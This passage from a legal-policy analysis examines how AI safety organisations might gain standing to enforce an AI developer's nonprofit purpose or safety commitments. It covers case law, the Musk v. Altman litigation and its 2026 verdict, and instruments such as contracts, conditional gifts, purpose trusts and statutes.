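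*Holt* is the closest precedent for a suit that a safety organisation's board nominee might want to bring. She could ask a judge, without the support of any other director, to stop the board from departing from the nonprofit's purpose. She would still have to prove that the board had done more than make a disputed judgement about how to serve that purpose. Releasing a model three months earlier than she thinks wise is a less obvious departure than changing what a college teaches, which was the issue in *Holt*.

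The other directors might respond to a lawsuit by removing the director who filed it. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, a San Diego charity, sued her colleagues over a settlement with the founder's son. The board then did not re-elect her, and a lower court held that she lost her standing when she lost her seat. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a director who has standing when she files keeps it after leaving the board, because otherwise the accused directors could end a case by voting out the person who brought it.

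The ruling protects a director only after she has filed suit. A board that suspects a suit is coming can remove her first if its rules allow, so a nominee would want the protections against removal described in the previous section. She would also want to keep her own dated notes of her objections, since she might have to prepare a complaint quickly.

Section 5142 gives the right to sue to the director, not the organisation that nominated her. The organisation could help pay her lawyers, but it could not order her to sue or decide when she should settle. A safety organisation can copy ICANN's separation of roles and keep its director out of litigation only if it has its own right to sue. Otherwise it can go to court only through her, and she must bring the case using what she learned as a director while still bound by her duty of confidentiality.

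### Donors and people with a "special interest"

A donor who makes an outright gift usually loses the right to control it. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had paid for nursing scholarships, and the university then closed its nursing school. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved any right to the money when it made the gift.

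A donor can have a stronger claim if a written agreement sets conditions on how the gift is used. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), the donor had given $1 million for a professorship under such an agreement. A California appeal court treated the agreement as a contract and allowed the donor to enforce it. The court added that the donor could have sued even if the gift had created a charitable trust.

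A donor's standing depends more on the written terms of the gift than on its size. A foundation that gave a developer $50,000 on condition that it publish certain test results might have standing, while one that gave $50 million for "general support" might not. The first foundation could demand the results or the return of its money, but the condition would not let it supervise the developer's safety in general. A safety organisation that gives nothing cannot sue on this basis, unless a contract gives it rights for some other reason.

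The special-interest doctrine, an exception for people whose stake in a charity differs from the general public's, might help an organisation that neither holds a board seat nor has made a gift. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), a leading example, trustees in Washington planned to close a home for elderly widows, and women eligible to live there sued. The District of Columbia's highest court let them proceed because the class of possible residents was small and clearly defined, and because closing the home was an extraordinary step that threatened the charity's purpose, not a routine management decision, which they could not have challenged.

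Blasko, Crossley and Lloyd surveyed such cases in *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector* (1993) and found that judges weighed several factors together, including how extraordinary the challenged act was, whether there were signs of fraud, whether the attorney general was willing and able to act, and how closely the plaintiff was connected to the charity. A safety organisation could appeal to the first and third factors. If a developer's nonprofit gave up control of its business and the attorney general did nothing, a judge might worry that nobody else would object.

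A safety organisation would have difficulty showing a close enough connection to the charity to sue. It may know far more about AI than most people, but the harm it fears would fall on everyone. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), a California appeal court turned away San Francisco residents who complained about the management of the city's art museums, because their interest was the same as the rest of the public's. Section 5142 does not mention special interests. Not for Private Gain asked that parties with a special interest be able to enforce OpenAI's mission, which these cases suggest they may not otherwise be able to do. A developer's documents could name particular organisations, but expertise alone is unlikely to give an organisation the right to sue under present law.

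### A Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California

*Holt* and *Turner* involved California charities, but OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, including directors' duties and who may sue on the corporation's behalf. Section 5142 is part of the code for nonprofits formed in California, so it may not cover a director of OpenAI's nonprofit.

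Delaware law gives directors less power to sue. Richard Schoon owned no shares in Troy Corporation, a private company, but sat on its board because one investor had the right to elect him. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that he could not bring a derivative suit against other directors. It explained that judges had originally allowed shareholders to bring such suits because wrongs to the corporation might otherwise go unremedied. Troy's shareholders could still sue, so the court saw no need to extend the right to a director.

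Schoon's position was much like that of a safety organisation's nominee, but his company had shareholders and a nonprofit has none. If the nonprofit also has no members, a lone director may be the only person inside it willing to sue. A Delaware judge could therefore use the reasoning in *Schoon* to allow the case. The judge could instead decide that turning the director away would cause no injustice, because the attorney general already protects the charity. Delaware has no ruling as clear as *Holt* on this point.

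A Delaware director has some narrower rights. She can ask the Court of Chancery to enforce her access to corporate records for a purpose related to her role, and to decide whether her removal was valid. These rights could help her keep her seat and stay informed, but they would not let her ask a judge to enforce the nonprofit's purpose.

California's attorney general has a stronger basis for suing a Delaware charity than a private director does. In its petition, the San Francisco Foundation stresses that OpenAI built up its assets in California and has its headquarters there. OpenAI registered to do business in the state in January 2016 and with the attorney general's registry of charities in 2017. The petition cites *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012) to show that California law can sometimes apply to companies incorporated elsewhere. In that case, a chief executive claimed that a Delaware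 company had dismissed him for reporting wrongdoing. The ruling shows that California will sometimes put its own public policy ahead of Delaware's rules, but it leaves unclear whether a nonprofit director could rely on section 5142.

A board seat therefore gives a director of a California nonprofit the right to sue, but it might not give a director of a Delaware nonprofit that right. A safety organisation negotiating with a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware should ask for the right to sue as a separate term, even if the nonprofit does all its work in San Francisco.

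### What a federal court would add

The Constitution allows federal courts to hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. A state cannot waive this requirement. California's highest court had said that the sponsors of a ballot measure could defend it for the state, but in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) the United States Supreme Court refused to hear them because they had no personal stake. A safety organisation with a right to sue under state law could face the same obstacle in federal court.

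Organisations have sometimes claimed disruption to their own work as the injury. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a fair-housing group said that a landlord's steering of tenants by race had interfered with its counselling and referral services. The Supreme Court accepted that as an injury. Many advocacy groups later argued that they too had been injured, because they had moved staff and money to oppose the defendant's conduct.

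In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court restricted the argument that an organisation can sue because it spent money responding to the defendant's conduct. Medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal rules on the drug mifepristone, citing their spending on studies and public campaigns. The court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and advocating against the defendant's conduct.

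Most of a safety organisation's work consists of activities like analysing a developer's models and warning the public about them. The money it spends on this work would not count as an injury, because the organisation chose to spend it. It would have a better case if the developer had promised it access for a testing service and then cut that access off, since this would directly stop the service from running. It could also sue on behalf of a member who had been injured, but not on behalf of one who merely fears the same catastrophe as everyone else.

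State courts do not have to follow the federal rule that a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, so an organisation without one should normally file in state court. If the developer moved the case to federal court and the judge found no such injury, she would ordinarily have to send it back to state court.

### Musk's attempts to enforce OpenAI's purpose

Musk could claim a more concrete stake in OpenAI than any safety organisation could. He had co-founded it, sat on its board until 2018 and given it $38 million, according to the figure used at trial. He first sued in February 2024, dropped the case, and filed again in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business that enriched them. The case is the fullest test so far of private enforcement against an AI developer, and Musk tried most of the available legal routes.

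Musk brought some of his claims on behalf of the nonprofit itself. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them for lack of standing, according to a later filing by OpenAI (2026). Musk had left OpenAI's board six years before he sued, and his co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, had left it in 2023. Even if California law applied, *Turner* would not have helped either of them, because it protects people who are directors when they file.

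Musk and Zilis also asked California's attorney general to make them relators. He refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, which OpenAI filed with the court the next day in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to press reports, the attorney general's office did not see how Musk's suit served the public interest. Musk had founded a competing developer, xAI, in 2023, and two months before the refusal he had led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. A safety organisation with no commercial stake would be a more suitable relator, but the attorney general would be just as free to refuse it.

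The informality of OpenAI's early days weakened Musk's contract claims. He argued that emails exchanged between 2015 and 2019 amounted to an express contract. Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025), which summarises the judge's ruling of 1 May 2025, reports that she dismissed this claim but allowed him to argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. The charitable trust claim also survived.

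That claim became central to the case. Musk had standing as the donor if his gifts had created a charitable trust with terms he could enforce, but not if they were ordinary donations, as Fortune (2025) explained after the judge's first major ruling, in March 2025. Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up", according to the order quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

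Musk lost the motion, but the judge wrote that if a trust existed and OpenAI was breaching it, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Local News Matters reported that she also agreed that "significant and irreparable harm" occurs when public money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a business. She offered an early trial on the trust claim in autumn 2025 because the whole case might not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

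In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, the journalist Garrison Lovely read the order as a sign that the claim could succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. His reading of the judge's remarks about harm is fair, but she had not found that OpenAI breached any duty. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had clear standing, while Musk's was uncertain. They settled the terms of the restructuring months before his claim reached trial.

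In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to decide the trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. In January 2026 she let the claim proceed, along with claims for fraud and unjust enrichment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026). She also let Musk pursue a claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI breach its duties. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her finding of "considerable evidence" that Microsoft might have known of wrongdoing. A donor's claim about an AI developer's charitable purpose had therefore survived every objection that could have stopped it before trial.

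The two sides were still arguing about standing shortly after the trial opened on 27 April. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes Musk's argument that a charitable solicitation statute empowered him to sue because OpenAI and Altman had solicited his donations and then misused them. OpenAI's lawyers replied during the trial that his gifts came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit entity.

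The trial also brought out hundreds of pages of private emails, text messages and meeting notes, including Brockman's diaries (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). A safety organisation would value the power to demand such documents almost as much as an injunction. But Musk obtained them only after his claims survived the early motions, and after two years of litigation that few charities could afford.

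### The verdict and what it left undecided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, a jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory because the judge had the final say on claims of this kind, but she adopted it and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the deadline to sue was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Counted back from August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) also reports. Musk said he did not understand the extent of OpenAI's change until 2023. OpenAI answered that a co-founder so close to its early decisions should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

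The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether anyone had profited unjustly. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the main claim. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival should count against him.

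The verdict also left a question about remedies unresolved. Musk wanted more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring reversed. OpenAI had objected that a plaintiff without standing to sue for the nonprofit could not seek money on its behalf. If the objection is correct, a donor might prove that a charity had betrayed its purpose and still be unable to obtain the court orders needed to correct it.

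Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit arm and said it had generated value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury did not need to accept or reject their evidence, because it found only that the suit was late. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless claimed that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

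Time limits complicate enforcement when a developer abandons its purpose gradually. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took more investment over the following years and restructured in 2025. A plaintiff who sues at the first step may have no harm to show, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline to challenge the conduct that mattered most. A safety organisation that follows a developer closely has less excuse for delay than a member of the public, and its published warnings could be evidence of when it knew of the problem.

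California's Government Code gives the state's attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. He could therefore have until 2029 to bring a claim that arose with the 2019 restructuring. A private plaintiff's three-year limit would have expired in 2022, unless she had good reason not to know of the claim.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Fortune that the jury had considered whether OpenAI wronged Musk, when the better question was whether it had wronged everyone else. But Musk had to frame the case around his own donations because they were his best claim to standing. An attorney general could have raised Gadinis's question directly.

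Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He would normally have had to wait for the whole case to end, because his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese commentary that follows the case into August, reports that she had not entered that judgment and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit is in a different case, about trade secrets.

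In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. The mediation covers every claim that has not reached final judgment, including the charitable trust claim. A settlement could therefore end the dispute before any appeal court decides whether Musk's donations gave him the right to enforce OpenAI's purpose.

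## Legal instruments that would give an outside organisation the right to sue

Musk spent more than two years arguing over whether old emails and donations gave him a right to enforce OpenAI's purpose. An outside organisation could avoid most of that argument by getting its right in writing before any dispute begins. The right could come from a contract, a conditional gift, membership in the nonprofit, a clause in a benefit corporation's articles, a purpose trust or a statute. Who can cancel the right matters as much as who can use it, because a developer that expects to be sued has a strong reason to cancel it.

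### Contracts, and promises made to somebody else

The simplest instrument is a contract between the developer and the organisation. The developer might promise to let the organisation test each new model before release, and the organisation might promise its evaluators' work in return. The organisation has to give something because American courts generally do not enforce a promise made for nothing. Either side can sue if the other breaks the contract. The developer cannot cancel the contract on its own unless the terms allow it, but most contracts have an end date, and the two sides can always agree to end it early.

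The main weakness of a contract is the remedy. Contract law normally compensates a plaintiff for lost money, and a safety organisation loses almost none when a developer skips a test. The contract should therefore let the organisation ask a judge to order the test or delay the release, though the judge may refuse.

An organisation that did not sign a contract can sometimes enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, a party the signatories intended to benefit. For example, two developers might promise each other to report serious accidents to a named safety group. California's Civil Code has let such a group sue since 1872, but only "before the parties thereto rescind it", so the developers could cancel the promise between themselves, at least until the group had relied on it.

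Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2019), in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC*, set out the test that California's courts now apply. Sharmalee Goonewardene, who worked for a travel company, said she had not received all her wages, and she sued both her employer and ADP, the firm that ran its payroll. She argued that the payroll contract was partly for the employees' benefit. Under the test, an outsider must show three things:

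- she would in fact benefit from the contract;
- a motivating purpose of the signatories was to benefit her, which takes more than their knowing that she might gain;
- letting her sue would fit the contract's objectives and what the signatories could reasonably expect.

Goonewardene lost because the court thought that employers hire payroll firms for their own benefit, and that suits by employees would add legal costs that ADP would pass on to its customers. The parties to a contract need not have considered lawsuits when they signed it, because the judge asks how a third party's suit would affect their aims in making the deal.

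An organisation that did not sign a contract cannot win a suit under it merely by showing that it benefits and that the signatories wanted it to. Oakland sued the National Football League over the Raiders' move to Las Vegas, claiming that the league had ignored its relocation policy. The law firm Severson & Werson notes that the city benefited from the policy and that helping host cities was one of its purposes. The city still lost because a suit by a city did not fit the policy's objectives, according to Daily Journal's *City of Oakland v. The Oakland Raiders*. St. Louis made a similar claim in Missouri over the Rams' move to Los Angeles, but that case ended in a settlement rather than a ruling, according to *All-out Blitz*.

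Promises to a government are especially hard for outsiders to enforce. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), an earlier case that Cantil-Sakauye discusses, companies had contracted with the federal government to train and employ unemployed people. Trainees who never got the jobs sued. The court accepted that the government had meant to help them, but rejected their claim because the contract had its own procedure for disputes and capped what the companies could owe. A safety organisation that tried to enforce a developer's promises to a state official would probably lose for the same reasons, unless the document said that the organisation could sue.

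Most of this trouble can be prevented by one sentence in the contract that names the organisation, states that it may sue, and forbids the signatories to change the promise without its consent.

### How far a contract can bind a Delaware board

Delaware law complicates contracts that restrict what a board may decide. Under section 141(a) of its corporation statute, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. A contract is neither, but every contract limits what a board can do later, so judges have had to decide which limits go too far.

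The best-known recent case is *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024), decided by the Court of Chancery. One day before its shares began trading, the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis. The agreement required his written consent for 18 categories of board action, covering "virtually everything the Board can do". The board also had to recommend his candidates for election and fill any seat one of them vacated with another of his nominees.

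Laster separated commercial contracts from agreements about who governs a company. An exclusive supply contract stops a board from buying elsewhere, and a loan may stop it from paying dividends, but nobody thinks these terms replace the board. The Moelis agreement was not part of a commercial deal, the board could never end it, and most of its terms directly controlled what the board could do. Laster struck down the consent requirements and several of the terms on board seats, though Moelis could still propose candidates. He said Moelis could have had nearly all of these powers lawfully by putting them in the charter or in a special class of preferred shares.

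A safety contract could fall on either side of Laster's line. A two-year agreement to test models for a fee resembles a supply contract, but a permanent veto over every release looks more like handing over the board's job, especially if the organisation supplies nothing in return.

The older cases that Laster reviews suggest how to draft something in between. Delaware's courts allowed a chief executive's contract that could have cost his company up to $20 million if the board interfered with him, because the board could still interfere if the company paid. They let a challenge proceed against a contract under which the company could owe up to $1 billion if a third of its directors changed. So a contract that makes a developer pay a moderate sum for releasing an untested model is legally safer than one that forbids the release. It is also a weaker deterrent, since a company with billions in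 revenue may choose to pay and release the model anyway.

A promise about procedure is easier to defend than a promise about the result. The Delaware Supreme Court has said that bylaws may define "the process and procedures" for a decision but may not dictate the decision. By analogy, a developer could promise to read an outside test report and wait 30 days before deciding on a release, but a promise to obey the report would be more doubtful. Even the procedural promise may need an exception for cases where the directors' fiduciary duties require them to act sooner, and a developer in a hurry would be tempted to use that exception.

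Nonprofit boards face similar limits. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the four trustees of a Delaware foundation had agreed in advance who would succeed each of them, and later agreed to always keep the board at four members. The charter allowed three to five trustees and let those in office fill vacancies as they saw fit. The court refused to enforce either agreement. If the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit privately agreed to give the next empty seat to a safety organisation's nominee, a later board could probably ignore the agreement, though a clause in the nonprofit's charter would be much harder to ignore.

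*Chapin* also shows that boards can use section 141(a) in their own defence. The trustees themselves asked the court to declare their agreement invalid. A developer could accept praise for signing a strict safety contract, then argue years later that its directors never had the power to sign it.

### Section 122(18)

Companies and their investors disliked the *Moelis* ruling because many of them had made similar agreements. Within six months, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added section 122(18). The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers older contracts, except those already in litigation. A company may now promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only with the consent of specified "persons or bodies", without putting the promise in its charter.

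The section covers only contracts with current or prospective stockholders, made in that capacity and in return for something the board considers adequate. An organisation that is neither a current nor a prospective stockholder cannot rely on it. Its contract depends on the company's older, general power to make contracts and on how the courts interpret section 141(a).

The developer could sell the organisation a single share and make the agreement with it as a stockholder. Alternatively, an existing stockholder, such as a controlling nonprofit, could make the agreement and name the organisation as the body whose consent the company needs. Under the statute, such bodies "may include" directors and stockholders, which suggests that they can include others. No court appears to have ruled on either arrangement involving a safety organisation.

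The legislature's official explanation lists several limits. The contract can provide remedies only against the company, so it cannot penalise a director for how she votes. Directors keep their fiduciary duties, and a court can refuse to enforce a contract if making or performing it would breach those duties. A term that contradicts the charter is unenforceable, and the charter can remove the company's power to make such contracts. An organisation that relies on section 122(18) should therefore ask for a say in charter amendments.

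In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's *Moelis* ruling because the challenge had come far too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) reports that the court did not decide whether the terms were valid and did not address the substance of the amendment.

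The court treated the agreement as voidable, not void, because, as Reed Smith's *Moelis Reversed* explains, the company could have reached the same result lawfully, for example by amending its charter. A void agreement never had any legal force, while a voidable one stands unless somebody challenges it in time. A safety contract that goes unchallenged for its first years may therefore become harder to overturn. A new contract lacks that protection, and the stockholders most likely to challenge it are those who expect to lose money from a delayed release.

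### The Bangladesh Accord

The Bangladesh Accord on Fire and Building Safety is a contract that gave outside organisations seats on a governing committee and a right to bring claims. It came after Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Western clothing brands already had codes of conduct for their suppliers, and auditors had inspected factories in the building, but no worker or union could enforce the codes against a brand.

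Two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord with the first brands the following month. Bangladeshi unions and, eventually, more than 200 companies also signed. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published their findings. Each brand promised to make its suppliers carry out repairs by set deadlines, to agree prices and terms that made the repairs affordable, and to stop buying from factories that refused.

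A steering committee ran the programme. The unions chose three members and the companies chose three. Neither side could outvote the other without the neutral chair, who came from the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. The committee hired the chief inspector and controlled the budget. Each brand paid up to $500,000 a year into the budget, depending on how much it bought from Bangladesh.

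The same committee heard disputes first and had 21 days to decide them by majority vote. Either party could then take the dispute to arbitration, where private judges make a final decision. The brands agreed in the Accord that a court in a company's home country could enforce the arbitrators' award. They also agreed that the award would fall under the New York Convention, a treaty that obliges courts in most countries to enforce foreign awards. A union that won would not have to depend on Bangladesh's courts or argue its case again in Germany or the United States.

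IndustriALL and UNI used the procedure twice, bringing cases against two brands in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers finish repairs on time nor helped make them affordable. The brands objected that the unions had not properly completed the committee stage. In September 2017 the arbitrators rejected that objection and let both cases proceed, but kept the brands' names secret.

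Both brands then settled, the first in December 2017 on confidential terms and the second in January 2018 for $2.3 million. Of that, $2 million went towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken its promises. Still, a union with no shares in a company and no seat on its board obtained money for repairs because the company had signed a contract the union could enforce.

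Safety organisations could copy much of this design. Several developers could sign one agreement, which would reduce each company's fear of falling behind the others, and a joint committee could hire the testers. The committee would govern the testing programme rather than the companies, so the agreement would interfere less with each board's powers under Delaware law than a veto over board decisions would. To have the right to start an arbitration, the organisations would need to sign as full parties. Four campaign groups, including the Clean Clothes Campaign, signed the Bangladesh Accord only as witnesses and did not have that right.

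Delay is a greater problem. The unions waited more than a year for a ruling that they could bring the cases at all. Repairs are still worth making late, but an order to test a model may be of little use if the developer released it a year earlier. The unions' claims were also easier to prove than a claim that a company was careless, because they concerned inspectors' lists of repairs with dates attached. The Accord ran for only five years, after which each brand could decide whether to sign a successor, and some did not.

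### A gift that passes to another charity

A donor can use a deed of gift or a will to give money or shares to one charity on condition that they pass to another if the first breaks its promises. English judges upheld such an arrangement in *Christ's Hospital v. Grainger* (1849), where a gift for the poor of Reading was to pass to a London charity if the town neglected the donor's instructions for a year. The second charity has a claim to the property itself, so it does not have to show a special interest in the first charity's work. In California, it could sue under the rule that allows suits by a person with a property interest in a charity's assets.

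Suppose a donor gives a developer's nonprofit $100 million in shares, on condition that the nonprofit publishes a safety evaluation before each major release. If it fails to, the shares go to a named safety organisation. The prospect of receiving them gives that organisation a strong financial incentive to watch the developer closely and pay for lawyers. This is one answer to Tallarita's complaint that outsiders lack strong incentives to enforce a commitment. But the organisation would profit from finding a breach, so a judge and the public would have reason to distrust its accusations. The donor could reduce this conflict of interest by naming a different charity to receive the shares.

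After accepting the gift, the developer cannot cancel the condition on its own. The donor and both charities might agree to release it. A court can also sometimes change the terms of a charitable gift that has become impracticable, usually after hearing from the attorney general.

The main weakness is that the second charity can claim the gift only if it can still find it. A developer will spend cash on computing power within months, while an endowment or a block of shares lasts longer. Courts also dislike forfeiture, so they tend to read an unclear condition as a wish with no legal penalty. A condition that takes away the whole gift for one late report is so harsh that the second charity may hesitate to use it.

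### Membership in the nonprofit

An outside organisation could become a voting member of the nonprofit that controls a developer. The nonprofit's articles or bylaws would create the membership. The organisation could then sue in the nonprofit's name through a member's derivative action, which California's code covers in a separate chapter. Members also vote on some fundamental changes, so they can act before a dispute reaches court.

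A board that created a membership might later try to abolish it. If the nonprofit is a California corporation, its articles may require a named outsider to approve any amendment to the articles or bylaws, according to a 2009 proposal by the State Bar of California. The organisation can protect itself by being named, and it need not be a director or a member to hold this power. If the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, the organisation would want an equivalent clause in the certificate of incorporation.

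A developer's nonprofit might worry about the powers a single member would hold, as ICANN's stakeholders did. It could admit several organisations as members so that none controls the others, but each would then need support from other members to elect directors or block an amendment.

The larger weakness is that a member of the nonprofit usually cannot sue the company below it over that company's decision to release a model. The member can instead claim that the nonprofit failed to protect its charitable purpose, for instance by not using its power to replace the company's directors. If the nonprofit has given away most of its control over the company, a member's right to sue the nonprofit will have little effect on what the company does.

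### Articles that name who may sue

In at least some states, for-profit companies can also use their founding documents to give an outsider the right to sue. The California Legislature's *AB361* created the benefit corporation in 2011, a for-profit form that resembles Delaware's PBC. It also created a lawsuit called a benefit enforcement proceeding, which lets a plaintiff claim that the company has failed to pursue its public benefit or that directors have neglected their duties towards it.

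Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 14623* lists everyone who may bring the proceeding. The company can sue for itself. A shareholder, a director, an owner of at least 5 percent of a parent company, and "other persons as have been specified in the articles or bylaws" can sue on the company's behalf. The clause does not require these other persons to own shares or hold office, so on its plain words a developer could name a safety organisation. The model benefit corporation law, which the nonprofit B Lab has promoted and many states have adopted with changes, contains nearly the same clause.

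A board can usually amend the bylaws without asking the shareholders, so it could quickly remove an organisation named only there. Changing the articles normally takes a shareholder vote too. The safest course would be to name the organisation in the articles and give it a share of a special class, with a rule that nobody can delete the clause without that class's approval.

Owning one share might by itself give an organisation the right to sue, because California's list includes "a shareholder" without setting a minimum holding. The organisation would have to follow the ordinary rules for derivative suits, which normally require a plaintiff to have held shares when the disputed act took place. It is unclear how those rules apply to a named outsider without shares, and no reported case appears to test the clause.

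The remedies are modest. The company does not have to pay damages for failing to create a public benefit, but a court can order it to cover the plaintiff's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees, if it finds that the company broke the law "without justification". Directors' duties are also loose. In California, they must consider the company's effects on society and the environment, but they can still choose profit. An organisation would want the articles to state a specific safety purpose, which would be easier to enforce.

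OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware has no equivalent clause. Its statute lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over a PBC director's balancing duty, as the next section describes. Not for Private Gain relied on section 102(b)(1) for the enforcement regime it called for in OpenAI's certificate. That section allows almost any provision on managing the company that is not "contrary to the laws of this State".

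That exception is a serious obstacle. If the statute lets only certain shareholders enforce the balancing duty, a provision that lets somebody else do so looks contrary to it. A developer could try to avoid the conflict by writing a separate duty into the certificate, such as a duty to give the organisation its test results before a release, and letting the organisation enforce only that. Dorff and Whitmer favour putting more detail about safety in the certificate, partly because the company has to file the certificate publicly. A court might accept a separate duty, but a developer that wanted certainty would have to reincorporate in California or another state whose law has the clause.

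### Purpose trusts

Most private trusts exist for particular people, who can sue the trustee. A purpose trust exists to pursue an aim, so it may have no beneficiary who could sue. Delaware solves this problem in section 3556 of its trust code, which allows trusts for noncharitable purposes to last forever and to be enforced by someone named in the trust document. If the document names nobody, a court can appoint someone.

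A safety organisation could be the enforcer of a purpose trust. For example, a developer's founders could put a block of voting shares into a trust whose purpose is the safe development of AI. The trustees would vote the shares, and if they elected directors who ignored safety, the organisation could ask a judge to correct or replace the trustees. The owners of Patagonia, the American clothing company, similarly moved all of its voting shares into a purpose trust in 2022. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a purpose trust.

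The trust document specifies who can cancel the arrangement. Founders give up little control if they can still revoke the trust or dismiss the enforcer. An irrevocable trust with an enforcer whom nobody at the company can remove would be among the most durable instruments. It would need its own funding to pay the trustees, enforcer and lawyers for as long as it lasts.

However, the enforcer's claim is against the trustees, not the developer. To stop a dangerous release, the enforcer would have to show that the trustees had failed in their duty. The trustees would then have to replace directors, and the new board would have to change the decision. The developer could release the model before this process finished. The founders could shorten the process by having the developer sign a safety contract with the trustees. The trustees could then sue the developer for breaching it, and the enforcer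 could go to court if they did not.

### A statute that lets private parties sue

Legislatures can create a right to sue even if developers don't agree to it. The federal Clean Water Act of 1972 allows citizens to sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case. The court can make the polluter pay penalties to the Treasury and cover the plaintiff's legal costs. In federal court, the plaintiff still has to show a concrete injury, which a river user can do more easily than a group worried about future AI.

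California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure on toxic chemicals, is a good model for giving a safety organisation the right to sue. Any person can sue "in the public interest" over a missing warning, without having suffered an injury, after notifying the attorney general and local prosecutors and giving them 60 days to act. A successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the civil penalties. A similar AI statute could let qualified organisations sue in state court when a developer fails to publish a required test, and could fund their work through a share of the penalties.

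Paying plaintiffs attracts some who care less about the public interest. Businesses have long complained that some lawyers use Proposition 65 mainly to collect settlements over trivial omissions. A similar complaint led California voters to amend the state's unfair competition law in 2004. The law had let anyone sue on the public's behalf, but private plaintiffs must now have lost money or property. An AI law could limit the problem by licensing a small number of organisations to sue, or by requiring a judge to approve every settlement.

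A developer cannot cancel a statutory right alone, but it can lobby for repeal, fund a ballot campaign like the one in 2004, or ask Congress to override the state. So far legislators have been cautious about creating such a right. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, allows only the attorney general to seek its civil penalties, although employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting dangers.

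### The six instruments compared

An organisation can combine these instruments. With a Delaware PBC, for example, it could take a single share of a special class, make a safety agreement as a stockholder under section 122(18), and have the charter forbid changes to either without its consent. Each part would protect the others from cancellation. The developer's board and existing shareholders would have to approve the charter terms, and they are most likely to do so when they need something in return, such as a regulator's approval or a donor's money. The table shows costs to the outside organisation, and its ratings are rough.

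| Instrument | Durability | Cost | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Medium. It lasts for its term, but a Delaware court may reject terms that tie the board too closely | Medium. The organisation must give something in return and pay for any lawsuit or arbitration | Needed |
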